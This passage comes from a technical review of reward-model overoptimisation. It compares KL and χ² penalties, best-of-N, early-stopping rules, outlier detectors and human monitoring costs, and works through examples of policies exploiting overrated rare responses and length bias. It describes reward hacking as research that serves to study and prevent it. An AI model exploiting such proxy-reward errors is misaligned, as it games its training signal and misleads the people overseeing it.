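The coefficient λ is never larger than the standard deviation of e, because u leaves out the error that comes from r̂ having the wrong scale. If the designer knows only that the mean squared error is at most a fraction f of the variance of r, Laidlaw and colleagues show that ρ is at least 1 − f. Tightening their proof raises this bound to √(1 − f), which gives λ ≤ σ̂√f. For normal rewards, the earlier conversion from pairwise accuracy gives λ = 0.95σ̂ at 60% accuracy, 0.71σ̂ at 75% and 0.31σ̂ at 90%.

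In the three-response example, this coefficient distinguishes the two cases, which the size of the error could not do. When the third response is overrated, ρ is 0.65 and λ is 0.60. The best policy assigns the three responses probabilities of 0, 0.35 and 0.65, with a guaranteed gain of 0.19 and an actual gain of 0.28. Its mean true reward is 0.68, compared with 0.57 for the best tilted policy. When the third response is underrated, ρ is 0.97 and λ is 0.20, and the best policy always gives the third response, which is the correct choice.

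How pessimistic is the theorem? Among all true rewards that have correlation ρ with the proxy, we can compute the worst one for a given policy. Let g be the policy's proxy gain divided by σ̂. The lowest possible true gain, in units of σ_r, is

ρ·g − √(1 − ρ²)·√(χ² − g²).

This is positive exactly when g exceeds √((1 − ρ²)·χ²), which is also when Laidlaw and colleagues' bound is positive. Their bound therefore identifies every policy that the correlation alone proves better than π0, but it understates the improvement.

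The formula also shows which policies are safest. The worst case disappears when χ² = g², which happens when w rises in a straight line with the proxy reward:

π(y) = π0(y)·[1 + (r̂(y) − mean)/b].

The true gain of such a policy is exactly ρσ̂σ_r/b, regardless of the error's other properties. A response that π0 almost never gives stays rare even if its score is very high. The gain is limited because probabilities can't be negative, so b must be at least the gap between the mean score and the lowest score. In the example, b = 0.7 gives a mean true reward of 0.71. But if the worst responses score 5σ̂ below the mean, the gain is at most ρσ_r/5.

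### The cost of caution

A designer who keeps the usual KL penalty can still use the theorem to choose β. Suppose proxy rewards are normal and ρ² is one half, which corresponds to 75% accuracy. The tilted policy has a proxy gain of σ̂²/β and a χ² of exp(σ̂²/β²) − 1. The table compares the guaranteed true gain with the gain if the error were independent of r, both in units of σ_r.

| β | KL (nats) | Guaranteed gain | Gain if the error is independent |
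|---|---|---|---|
| 1.46σ̂ | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| 0.89σ̂ | 0.63 | 0 | 0.79 |
| 0.25σ̂ | 8 | −2,975 | 2.83 |

The bound is highest near 0.23 nats and guarantees nothing beyond 0.63 nats. If the error were independent, a designer who stopped at 0.23 nats instead of 8 would give up more than four fifths of the available gain. The designer can't tell from ρ whether the error is independent, because the same correlation is possible either way.

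Under the same assumptions, replacing KL with √χ² in training raises the guaranteed gain from 0.19 to 0.34, and the gain with independent error from 0.48 to 0.74. For the best policy, w is then zero below a threshold score and rises linearly above it. This policy is still within about 0.83 nats of π0.

No choice of divergence can extend this kind of guarantee to the distances common in RLHF. At a KL divergence of 8 nats, √χ² is at least 55, so the proxy gain would have to exceed 39σ̂ before the theorem guaranteed any improvement with ρ² = 0.5, and 7.7σ̂ even with ρ = 0.99. For normal proxy rewards, the largest possible gain at that distance is 4σ̂.

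For every ρ strictly between zero and one, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which some policy improves on π0 under both r̂ and r, but the bound is never positive. Maximising the bound would then leave the policy at π0. The theorem guarantees that maximising the bound does no worse than π0, but whether it can also yield an improvement depends on the case.

### Results in five environments

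Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in the four settings named earlier and in a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. All but RLHF involve long sequences of actions, in which a small change to each action can lead to very different situations later. For example, giving slightly less insulin at each step eventually takes a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The researchers prove that penalising changes in the action probabilities can't guarantee an improvement in such settings. The theorem requires χ² between the two policies' *occupancy measures*, which describe how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action. A chatbot that gives one response per prompt has no later situations to reach, so the two penalties are the same.

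The table shows the median true reward over five random seeds. Results for each type of penalty use the coefficient that gave the highest true reward, and results for occupancy penalties use the better of two versions.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on occupancy | χ² on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
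| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −10.68 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 7.07 | 9.17 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | same as on actions | 16.94 |

Penalising occupancy instead of actions mattered more than replacing KL with χ², and in the pandemic simulation KL did slightly better than χ². The grid-world result overstates the benefit of every penalty, because the base policy there was a policy trained on the true reward with 10% random actions added, so staying close to it was already a good strategy.

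In RLHF, the difference between 16.94 and 16.81 is small, but the χ² penalty was more reliable. Judged by GPT-4o-mini, the policies trained with χ² beat the base policy 52% to 54% of the time across all five seeds. With KL the range was 12% to 54%, so at least one run had exploited the proxy. The χ² penalty was also easier to tune, since policies trained with it beat the base policy at every coefficient tested from 0.0008 to 0.08, while those trained with KL did so only at 0.025 and 0.08. The models were small: a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, a 70-million-parameter proxy and an 8-billion-parameter reward model standing in for r.

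That comparison doesn't test the formula for λ, because the coefficient was chosen using true reward. The full results come closer to testing it. The next table gives the true reward for the χ² penalty on situations and actions together, with the coefficient in units of σ̂.

| λ/σ̂ | ρ at which the formula gives it | Traffic (thousands) | Glucose (thousands) | Grid world | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
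| 1 | 0 | −1.85 | −113.3 | 7.99 | −12.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | −1.38 | −50.9 | 8.61 | −12.34 |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | −1.15 | −47.5 | 9.17 | −12.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | −1.35 | −55.2 | 9.16 | −12.02 |
| 0.05 | 0.999 | −54.35 | −93.3 | 9.04 | −11.65 |
| 0.02 | 0.9998 | −58.21 | −127.0 | 0.60 | −11.17 |
| 0.01 | 0.99995 | −59.11 | −164.0 | 0.53 | −27.16 |

The best coefficient was 0.2σ̂ in three environments and 0.02σ̂ in the fourth. The formula gives these values only for correlations of 0.98 and 0.9998, respectively. If rewards are normally distributed, even a correlation of 0.98 corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of 94%, far above the roughly 70% that Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models reached on human preferences. So unless a proxy is exceptionally good, the formula gives a stronger penalty than the best one in these experiments.

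But making the penalty too strong usually sacrificed little of the possible improvement. A coefficient of 0.5σ̂ achieved at least 80% of the best improvement over the base policy in traffic, glucose and the grid world, though none in the pandemic simulation. Weaker penalties than the best one often did severe harm. In traffic, the median at 0.1σ̂ was still good, but results varied enormously between seeds, and at 0.05σ̂ the median fell sharply. In the pandemic simulation, halving the best coefficient reduced true reward from −11.17 to −27.16.

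At λ = σ̂, the penalty is at least as strong as the formula requires for any positive correlation, so the best policy for the penalised objective is guaranteed to be no worse than the base policy. In the glucose simulation, however, the trained policy was much worse (−113.3 against −72.6), probably because training was imperfect. Laidlaw and colleagues can't compute χ² between occupancy measures directly, so they estimate it with a second network, and PPO only approximately optimises the resulting objective.

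The RLHF coefficients can't be compared with the formula, because the experiment penalised χ² instead of its square root. The two penalties can lead to the same policies, but with different coefficients.

### Pessimism and coverage

A separate line of theory, from offline reinforcement learning, compares the trained policy with the best policy the designer could hope to match. In this setting, an algorithm must learn from a fixed dataset. Under the principle of *pessimism*, it evaluates each policy using the least favourable rewards consistent with the data, so that it avoids responses it has little data on.

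Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, assume that the designer knows the root-mean-square error ε under π0. They measure how well π0 covers a target policy π* by

C* = E_π*[π*(y)/π0(y)] = 1 + χ²(π*‖π0).

If π* draws only from the best 1% of π0's responses, C* is 100. They prove that no algorithm, however much computation it uses, can guarantee a shortfall from π* of less than a quarter of ε√C*. A χ² penalty matches this bound up to a constant factor.

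The argument also yields the penalty coefficient. Let π̂ maximise E_π[r̂] − (β/2)·χ², and let Ĉ be its own coverage. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the mean error to ε√C* under π* and to ε√Ĉ under π̂. Since π̂ scores at least as well as π* on the penalised objective, its shortfall in true reward is at most

ε√C* + (β/2)·(C* − Ĉ) + ε√Ĉ.

The terms with Ĉ never add up to more than ε²/(2β), which leaves

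shortfall ≤ ε√C* + β·C*/2 + ε²/(2β).

The second term is the cost of being too cautious to reach π*, and the third is the cost of exploiting errors. Their sum is smallest at

β = ε/√C*,

where the shortfall is at most 2ε√C*. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the designer wants to match the best 1% of responses. With ε = 0.01, β should be 0.001 and the policy comes within 0.2 of the target. With ε = 0.1, the guarantee is 2, which is useless.

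This formula is the most direct way to set the penalty from a known average error ε, but it also requires C*. A more ambitious target has a larger C* and calls for a weaker penalty. The designer doesn't know which target offers the best compromise, because that depends on the true reward. Setting β = ε avoids having to choose a target but weakens the guarantee, from 0.2 to about 0.6 in the example with ε = 0.01.

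In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) study the error that comes from having a limited number n of human comparisons. Their guarantee has the same three terms, with ε replaced by a quantity proportional to 1/√n, so four times as many comparisons justify half the penalty. They ask whether overoptimisation occurs because the data contain too little information or because algorithms use the data badly, and conclude that better algorithms can avoid much of it. This assumes that the model class can represent the right answer, so that the error disappears as n grows. More comparisons would not reduce systematic error from annotators' shared biases, so they would not justify a smaller penalty for that error.

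The constants also make the formula hard to use. In the Bradley–Terry model, comparisons between responses of very different quality almost always come out the same way, so it is hard to estimate the size of the difference from them. The error term in the guarantee therefore contains a factor of exp(2R), where R is the range of the true reward. This factor is about 400 for R = 3. Huang and colleagues state that they don't know how to select the best β from data, because it depends on the unknown coverage and true reward of each policy.

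Both papers argue that no β for a KL penalty can do as well in general. The tilted policy can multiply a response's probability by up to about exp(R/β), while a χ² penalty limits the factor to about 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the factors are about 22,000 and 11. A KL penalty strong enough to prevent large increases for overrated rare responses also prevents the moderate increases that good responses need. The proposed training method therefore combines the two divergences by replacing log w with w + log w in the objective of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

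### Is best-of-N good enough?

Best-of-N has no penalty coefficient, so N has to control both the amount of search and the exposure to error. It multiplies no response's probability by more than N, which limits the error it picks up to ε√N. But N also has to be large enough to find good responses. Huang and colleagues show that, ignoring logarithms and constants, the shortfall is at most

R·C*/N + ε√N,

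where R is again the range of the reward. The best N makes this proportional to ε^(2/3), and they prove that best-of-N can't do better in the worst case. At ε = 0.01, ε^(2/3) is 0.046, over four times the ε that a χ² penalty achieves when C* and R are held fixed.

They also describe an algorithm that applies the χ² penalty without training. It draws responses from π0 and uses their scores to find the threshold below which the ideal policy gives a response no probability. It then accepts or rejects further draws so that the result follows that policy. This takes roughly R/β draws, and more draws don't weaken the algorithm's guarantee. On a set of school-level maths problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, while this algorithm's accuracy levelled off.

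Sriraman and Block replied in 2026 that well-tuned best-of-N mostly did better in those experiments, either in accuracy or in the number of samples it needed. They attribute best-of-N's theoretical disadvantage to measuring squared error and mean true reward, since it disappears, up to a logarithmic factor, when they measure ranking errors and win rate instead. Squared error lets a few badly overrated responses lower the mean reward without limit, whereas a lost comparison counts the same however bad the response is. Under their preferred measures, the χ² rule can be worse than a simpler method by any factor, even with the best β.

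Even so, best-of-N still exploits errors when N is too large. Their simpler method draws many responses and picks one at random from the top 1/M by proxy reward. Its KL divergence from π0 is log M, so choosing M is the same as choosing a KL budget, and we can derive the choice from the pairwise error rate ε_pw (one minus the accuracy when there are no ties). Such a policy wins a fraction 1 − 1/(2M) of comparisons according to r̂. It multiplies no probability by more than M, so r̂ and r disagree on at most a fraction M·ε_pw of those comparisons. The true win rate is therefore at least

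1 − 1/(2M) − M·ε_pw.

This is largest at M = 1/√(2ε_pw), where it equals 1 − √(2ε_pw). The matching budget is

K = ½·log(1/(2ε_pw)).

At 98% accuracy, the budget is 1.6 nats and the guaranteed win rate is 80%. At 90%, the budget is 0.8 nats and the guaranteed win rate is 55%. Below 87.5%, the guaranteed win rate is less than the 50% that π0 achieves against itself. By this standard, a measured accuracy of 70% justifies no optimisation, even if labelling noise didn't affect the measurement. In experiments, however, best-of-N regularly improves true reward with reward models much less accurate than 87.5%. The guarantee has to cover the case where all of the reward model's mistakes fall on its highest-scoring responses, which an average error rate can't rule out.

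## When should optimisation stop?

A designer can also omit the KL penalty and stop training early. The policy starts at π0 and usually moves further away as training continues, so the stopping time controls the distance, much as a KL budget does. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping time from a known limit on the reward model's error, expressed as an angle.

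### Why true reward turns down

Their theory covers agents that take sequences of actions. It describes each policy by its occupancy measure η, the frequencies of situations and actions that Laidlaw and colleagues also used:

η(s, a) = Σ γᵗ · Pr(situation s and action a at step t).

The sum runs over all steps t, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. A policy's expected total reward is the sum of each entry of η times the reward for that situation and action, so it is linear in η. The occupancy measures of all possible policies fill a convex shape with flat faces, whose corners correspond to policies that never randomise.

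For a language model that answers a single prompt, η is the list of response probabilities. With three responses, the possible values of η form a triangle, and each corner represents a policy that always gives one particular response.

θ is the angle between the proxy reward and the true reward, as defined earlier. For sequences of actions, subtracting the mean is not enough, and we have to remove every part of a reward that no policy can influence. The angle is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

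Suppose training always moves in the direction that raises proxy reward fastest. Inside the shape, this is the direction of the proxy reward itself, so true reward also rises as long as θ is below 90 degrees. Eventually the path hits a face, where the probability of some action has reached zero and can't fall further. The path then bends to follow the face, and true reward may rise or fall in the new direction. Each bend can only lower the rate at which proxy reward rises, and Karwowski and colleagues explain that true reward becomes more likely to fall as this rate drops.

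The three-response example has one such bend. The reference policy is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the proxy rewards are (0, 1, 2) and the true rewards are (0, 1, 0.5). The steepest path moves probability from the first response to the third until the policy is (0, 0.3, 0.7), which raises true reward from 0.40 to 0.65. The first response then has zero probability, so proxy reward can rise further only if probability moves from the second response to the third, which lowers true reward to 0.50.

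### A stopping rule based on the angle

Let φ be the angle between a training step and the proxy reward. Per unit of movement, the step raises proxy reward by cos φ times the steepest possible rate. A true reward within θ of the proxy is at most φ + θ from the step, so the step can't lower any such reward if φ + θ is at most 90 degrees. Above 90 degrees, the step lowers at least the true reward that lies θ from the proxy on the side opposite the step.

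The condition φ + θ ≤ 90° is the same as cos φ ≥ sin θ. Training should therefore stop before the first step for which

proxy gain ÷ distance moved < sin θ × steepest rate.

At 45 degrees, the threshold is 71% of the steepest rate. It is 31% at 18 degrees and 95% at 72 degrees.

Karwowski and colleagues state that, if the rate never rises along the path, the policy at this point has the highest worst-case true reward on the path. The worst case covers all true rewards of a given magnitude within θ of the proxy. For steepest ascent, this holds exactly if the path has been straight until that point. After several bends, the policy with the highest worst-case reward can come slightly later, because the true reward that would fall next may not be the one that has gained least so far.

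In the example, θ is 60 degrees, so the threshold is 87%. After the bend, proxy reward rises at only half the steepest rate, so the rule stops there. True reward at the bend is 0.65, compared with 0.57 for the best tilted policy. If the reward model instead underrated the third response by 1.5, θ would be 14 degrees and the threshold 24%. Training would then correctly continue to the corner where the policy always gives the third response. The correlation ρ also distinguishes these two cases.

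Setting θ too low removes the protection. A designer who assumed 20 degrees when the third response was overrated would have a threshold of 34%, never stop, and end with a true reward of 0.50. Karwowski and colleagues warn that in the worst case such a designer loses as much as one who uses no rule. Setting θ too high is safe but can stop optimisation too early. A designer who assumed 60 degrees when the third response was underrated would stop with a true reward of 2.75, when 3.50 was available.

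### Results in small simulated environments

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in grids, grids with a cliff edge, trees, and random environments with up to 512 situations. In each environment they drew two random rewards, used one as the true reward, and blended the two to make ten proxies at increasing distances from it. They optimised each proxy with increasing strength. In 19.3% of 30,400 runs, true reward rose and then fell. This never happened with the stopping rule, but the researchers knew both rewards and could give the rule the correct θ.

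The rule often stopped runs that would have gone well. The table shows how much true reward stopping lost in runs where an entropy bonus controlled the strength of optimisation.

| Environment | Mean loss | Median loss | Loss exceeded in a quarter of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random environments | 10% | 0.1% | 15% |
| Trees | 20% | 10% | 36% |
| Grids | 29% | 21% | 46% |
| Grids with one penalty-free path | 41% | 36% | 70% |
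| Grids with a cliff | 44% | 44% | 72% |

The average losses range from 10% to 44%. In the random environments, the loss from stopping was usually close to zero, but a minority of large losses raised the mean. Losses were also smaller when θ was small. Because of these losses, Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a fall in true reward is essential.

The angle is a weak predictor of what happens in a particular run. In further experiments in random environments, proxies further from the true reward tended to cause larger falls and earlier peaks, but the distance explained only 8% of the variance in the size of the fall and 12% in the position of the peak.

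### The rule for a language model

To apply the rule to a language model, a designer first has to decide how to weight the responses. Karwowski and colleagues count every situation and action equally. Almost all the strings a language model could produce are nonsense, so an angle computed with equal weights would mostly depend on how the reward model scores nonsense.

Weighting by π0 is more natural, and the same proof applies. The cosine of the angle θ is then the correlation ρ, the steepest rate is the standard deviation σ̂ of the proxy rewards, and a policy's distance from π0 is √χ². The threshold sin θ × steepest rate becomes σ̂√(1 − ρ²), which equals the penalty coefficient λ that follows from Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem. Their theorem applies the test to the final policy relative to π0, whereas the stopping rule applies it to each successive step.

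The stopping rule is therefore just as cautious. If proxy rewards are normal and training passes through the tilted policies, the rate at a distance of K nats is exp(−K)/√(1 + 2K) times the steepest rate. With the usual conversion from pairwise accuracy to ρ, training would stop at 0.03 nats for a reward model with 60% accuracy, 0.19 nats for 75% and 0.73 nats for 90%. By comparison, Gao and colleagues' best-of-N experiments went as far as 10 nats.

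### Curves fitted to earlier runs

A less cautious approach is to predict the peak from experience. In 2022, Gao and colleagues fitted simple curves to the gold reward, using the square root of the KL divergence, d = √KL, as the measure of distance. With constants a and b fitted separately for each method, the gain in gold reward over π0 is

- d·(a − b·d) for best-of-N, and
- d·(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning.

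Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at d = a/(2b) for best-of-N and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that b decreased smoothly as reward models got larger.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* chose its best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000, a KL of 6 nats, and the curve correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000, a KL of 10 nats. The reinforcement-learning curve can't be right very close to π0, because its slope there is infinite. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. This suggests that a KL budget found with a small policy might also work for a larger one, although two sizes are little evidence.

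If the best-of-N curve holds, two measurements of true reward are enough to find a and b. If the gain is 0.8 at 1 nat (N ≈ 6) and 1.2 at 4 nats (N ≈ 150), then a = 1 and b = 0.2, and the predicted peak is at 6.25 nats (N ≈ 1,400). A second measurement of 1.1 would move the predicted peak to 4.4 nats (N ≈ 220), and one of 1.3 would move it to 10 nats (N ≈ 60,000). Small errors in measuring true reward therefore make the predicted stopping point very uncertain.

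A moderate mistake in the stopping point costs little, though, because the curves are flat near the peak.

| KL at stopping ÷ KL at the peak | Share of the peak gain kept, best-of-N | Share kept, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 75% | 85% |
| 1/2 | 91% | 95% |
| 2 | 83% | 92% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |

Going too far costs more than stopping short by the same factor, so an uncertain designer should stop early.

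Developers can also collect new comparisons on the current policy's responses, retrain the reward model, and continue optimising. Gao and colleagues calculate the benefit by assuming that a and b stay the same after each retraining and that the distances d of successive rounds add up. Under these assumptions, using k rounds multiplies both the best total distance and the gain at that distance by k. They did not test this result, and they expect it to fail once the rounds become too short.

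### Stopping early compared with a penalty

Gao and colleagues also trained policies with various KL penalties. The gold reward depended only on the policy's KL divergence from π0, not on the penalty. The penalty made the gold reward settle earlier, so its effect resembled early stopping. It also increased the proxy reward at a given KL without measurably improving the gold reward, which widened the gap between the two. They caution that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

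There is a theoretical reason to expect the two methods to be similar. Suppose that each training step chooses the policy that maximises

E_π[r̂] − (1/s)·KL(π‖current policy)

for some small s. By the formula for the tilted policy, this multiplies each current probability by exp(s·r̂) and renormalises. After n steps, the policy is proportional to π0·exp(n·s·r̂), which is the tilted policy for β = 1/(n·s). For this ideal optimiser, stopping after n steps and training to convergence with that β give exactly the same policy. PPO is only roughly like this, but its objective also discourages large departures from a recent version of the policy.

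The equivalence holds only for a KL penalty. A χ² penalty leads to policies that aren't tilted, so this optimiser would not reach them at any stopping time.

When early stopping and a KL penalty give equally good policies, developers can choose whichever is more convenient. A single run without a penalty passes through a range of KL distances, so developers can save checkpoints and choose between them afterwards, whereas testing several values of β takes several runs. But a run with a suitable penalty settles near its final distance, so the exact stopping time matters less.

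### Training directly on preferences

Methods such as DPO have no separate reward model whose error a designer could measure, but overoptimisation still occurs. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β, and GPT-4 judged the results against human-written summaries.

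For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. The smallest model began to overoptimise almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no overoptimisation with IPO. When β was small, the 6.9-billion-parameter models mostly performed best after seeing a quarter of the training data, and then got worse.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the form Gao's group used for best-of-N, fitted about equally well. So Rafailov and colleagues confirmed the overall shape in a new setting, but we can't tell from their data which formula is right.

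Ordinary training statistics were poor guides to when to stop. For DPO and SLiC, accuracy at predicting preferences had little or no relation to the quality of the model's summaries. IPO showed a weak relation, which disappeared among models of the same size. The training loss was no more useful.

A finite set of comparisons leaves much of the policy undetermined. Suppose there are three possible responses, and the data contain two labels comparing the first and second, one in favour of each. The DPO loss then depends only on the relative probabilities of those two responses. If π0 gives them equal probability, a policy that splits its probability evenly between them minimises the loss. So does a policy that almost always gives the third response, about which the data contain no information, and splits the remaining probability evenly between the first two. A designer therefore needs some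 evidence from outside training to choose between these policies.

### Using true labels to set N or β

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use measurements of true reward to choose the strength of optimisation. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, takes a set of responses with both proxy and true scores and works as follows for best-of-N:

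1. Replace each proxy score with its percentile u, so that u is uniform between 0 and 1 under π0.
2. The response that best-of-N selects then has a percentile with density N·uᴺ⁻¹. Use this density to calculate the average true reward for any N.
3. Find the N at which the derivative of this average is zero, and round it to a whole number.

For soft best-of-N, true reward peaks where its covariance with the proxy percentile is zero under the current policy. The condition for the tilted policy is similar, because as 1/β increases, mean true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance of r and r̂ under that policy. In the three-response example with the overrated response, this covariance falls from 0.07 at β = 1 to about zero near β = 0.7, where true reward peaks, and then to −0.03 at β = 0.5. The point where the sign changes cannot be predicted from the correlation measured on π0's responses,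 which is 0.65.

If true reward is bounded and changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises, then its average also changes direction at most once as N grows, which makes the peak simple to search for. Khalaf and colleagues claim this for any bounded true reward, but the second condition is also needed.

As a counterexample, suppose the true reward is 1 for responses in the top 0.1% by proxy score, 0 for the rest of the top 3%, 1 for the rest of the top 20%, and 0 below that. The average true reward is 0.17 at N = 1, 0.64 at N = 10, 0.14 at N = 100 and 0.63 at N = 1,000. Stopping at the first peak would miss the later rise, and testing only N = 1 and N = 1,000 would miss the fall between them. When the error is irregular, checking several values of N is safer than relying on one zero of the derivative.

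The experiments used many more true scores than people could provide. Khalaf and colleagues trained 44-million-parameter proxies on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons and scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, about ten million in all. A gold reward model supplied the true scores. HedgeTune found the peak in runs where best-of-N overoptimised. When the proxy conflicted with the gold model from the start, the best choice was to keep π0.

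A designer who labels a random sample of responses from π0 needs many labels to estimate true reward at large N, because best-of-N selects from the very top of the distribution, where few of the sampled responses fall. A sample of n labels gives only as much information as about 2n/N labels of independent best-of-N responses. At N = 1,000, matching 100 such labels would take 50,000 from the random sample. Running best-of-N at a few values of N and labelling only the responses it selects takes far fewer labels.

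For a tilted policy, a designer can test different strengths without training. Khalaf and colleagues show that best-of-N gives almost exactly a tilted policy when the number of candidates is one plus a random number from a Poisson distribution. For uniformly distributed proxy rewards, its KL is less than 0.007 nats above the tilted policy's at the same mean reward. The designer can therefore locate the peak by sampling, though PPO may reach the same proxy reward at a much larger KL.

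### Detecting unusual responses

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) propose a warning signal that needs no true labels during training. It relies on InfoRM, a reward model they introduced in an earlier conference paper. InfoRM compresses each response into a short vector before scoring it, and its training discourages the vector from keeping information that doesn't help to predict preferences. For four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the responses that GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward model had vectors far from those of π0's responses.

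To measure this, Miao and colleagues compute the mean and covariance of the vectors for π0's responses. They then measure each new response's Mahalanobis distance from the mean, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where π0's responses vary little. If π0's vectors are approximately normal, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution. The method uses this distribution to flag a response if π0 would produce one farther from the mean less than 1% of the time. The share of flagged responses stayed low early in training and then rose sharply when the policy was exploiting the reward model. They suggest using this rise as a signal to stop and to tune the penalty.

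They also penalised this distance instead of KL. On prompts that tested helpfulness, the resulting Llama 2 7B model won 57% of comparisons against one trained with the same reward model and a KL penalty, and lost 13%. On prompts that tested harmlessness, it won 30% and lost 24%. The choice of distance affected quality here, whereas Gao and colleagues found no benefit from adding a KL penalty.

The method has weaknesses as a stopping signal. The experiments used GPT-4 to check for familiar problems, such as excessive caution, irrelevance and repetition, so they can't show whether the signal would catch an unfamiliar one. The test also examines each response separately, so it could miss the overuse of lists that Eisenstein and colleagues observed, because an individual list may look ordinary if π0 already writes some. The signal also depends on InfoRM, because outliers in a standard reward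 model's vectors did not reliably correspond to exploitation.

### What human monitoring costs

The most direct check is to pause optimisation at intervals and ask people to compare the policy's responses with π0's. When the win rate is near 50%, its standard error from n independent comparisons is 0.5/√n, so measuring it to within 3 percentage points at two standard errors takes about 1,100 comparisons. Even then, a real fall of 3 points from a known level would be detected at that threshold only about half the time. If developers compare each checkpoint with π0, measuring the difference between two checkpoints' win rates to within 3 points takes about 2,200 comparisons per checkpoint, because both win rates are uncertain. Comparing the two checkpoints directly takes about 1,100 in total.

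Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model instead of people because of this expense. They point out that the effects are small and that fitting a curve requires many measurements. If annotators get a random 25% of labels wrong, differences in win rate look half as large as they are, so the same precision takes four times as many comparisons.

Developers can limit the total number of comparisons by spacing the checks widely. If they test at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 nats, one checkpoint will lie within a factor of √2 of any peak in that range. That checkpoint keeps at least 96% of the peak gain, according to Gao and colleagues' curves. Five checks require about 5,500 comparisons, compared with the 46,000 that Coste and colleagues used to train their reward models. If two checkpoints are too close to separate, the earlier one is safer.

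A language model can replace the human judges at much lower cost. Rafailov and colleagues and Miao and colleagues both used GPT-4 this way in their experiments. But if the judge and the reward model overrate the same features, the measured win rate can keep rising after true reward has started to fall.

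## What happens when the error is systematic?

A reward model with systematic error misscores recognisable kinds of response, so a policy can earn proxy reward by producing more of the kinds it overrates. Two reward models with the same average error can therefore have very different effects, depending on which responses they overrate.

### A rare exploit

Suppose the reward model scores every response correctly except one, an *exploit* that π0 produces once in a million draws. The rewards of the other responses follow a standard normal distribution under π0. The exploit's true reward is 0, which is average, but the reward model scores it at 10. The root-mean-square error under π0 is then 10 × √(10⁻⁶) = 0.01.

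Before renormalising, tilting multiplies the exploit's probability by exp(10/β) and the total probability of ordinary responses by exp(1/(2β²)). The exploit's share of the tilted policy is therefore

10⁻⁶·exp(10/β) / [10⁻⁶·exp(10/β) + exp(1/(2β²))].

| β | Share of the exploit | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward | KL (nats) | Correlation of r̂ and r under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
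| very large | 0.0001% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.99995 |
| 1 | 1.3% | 1.12 | 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.61 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2.21 | 1.11 | 1.9 | −0.06 |
| 0.67 | 50% | 5.74 | 0.75 | 6.8 | −0.60 |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 9.88 | 0.03 | 13.6 | −0.83 |

As β decreases, true reward peaks at about 1.1, near β = 0.81, and then collapses. When β is halved from 1 to 0.5, the exploit goes from an occasional response to nearly the only one.

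Independent normal error of the same size would do almost no harm. At β = 0.5, the policy's mean true reward would be 2.0, the same as with a perfect reward model, and its KL would be only 0.0002 nats higher. The correlation between r̂ and r under π0 is 0.99995 with either kind of error. The reward model with the exploit even ranks more pairs correctly (99.9999%) than the one with random error (99.7%).

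A KL penalty fails here because a policy that always gives the exploit is only log(10⁶) = 13.8 nats from π0, however high the exploit scores. At β = 0.5 the penalty is 6.9, less than the exploit's proxy reward of 10. With a penalty of 0.01·√χ², the result is different. If a policy raises the exploit's probability to q and leaves the other responses in their original proportions, √χ² is about 1,000q. The penalty is then about 10q, which cancels the gain in proxy reward at every q. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the gain in proxy reward for a given √χ², and this policy reaches that limit exactly.

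A rarer exploit can defeat a stronger KL penalty, because as a response becomes rarer, the overrating that a given root-mean-square error allows grows much faster than the overrating that a given β can offset. With the same error of 0.01, a one-in-a-billion response could score 316 and would take over the optimised policy at any β below about 15. At β = 15, optimisation raises the true reward of ordinary responses by only 0.07. Even if no response had a probability below one in a billion, β = 0.5 would be safe only for a root-mean-square error below about 0.0003. Most paragraph-length answers are far less likely than one in a billion, so the error would have to be smaller still.

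In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri and colleagues state that low training error does not guarantee low regret. Regret is the shortfall in true reward compared with the best policy.

### A bias towards length

A systematic error can also affect common responses. Suppose each response has a content quality q and a length ℓ, which are independent and standard normal under π0. The reward model's score is r̂ = q + ℓ, but the true reward is r = q − ℓ²/4, so responses of unusual length are slightly worse and extremely long ones are much worse.

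Tilting raises the means of q and ℓ by 1/β each and leaves their spreads unchanged. The KL is therefore 1/β², and the gain in true reward is

1/β − 1/(4β²) = √K − K/4.

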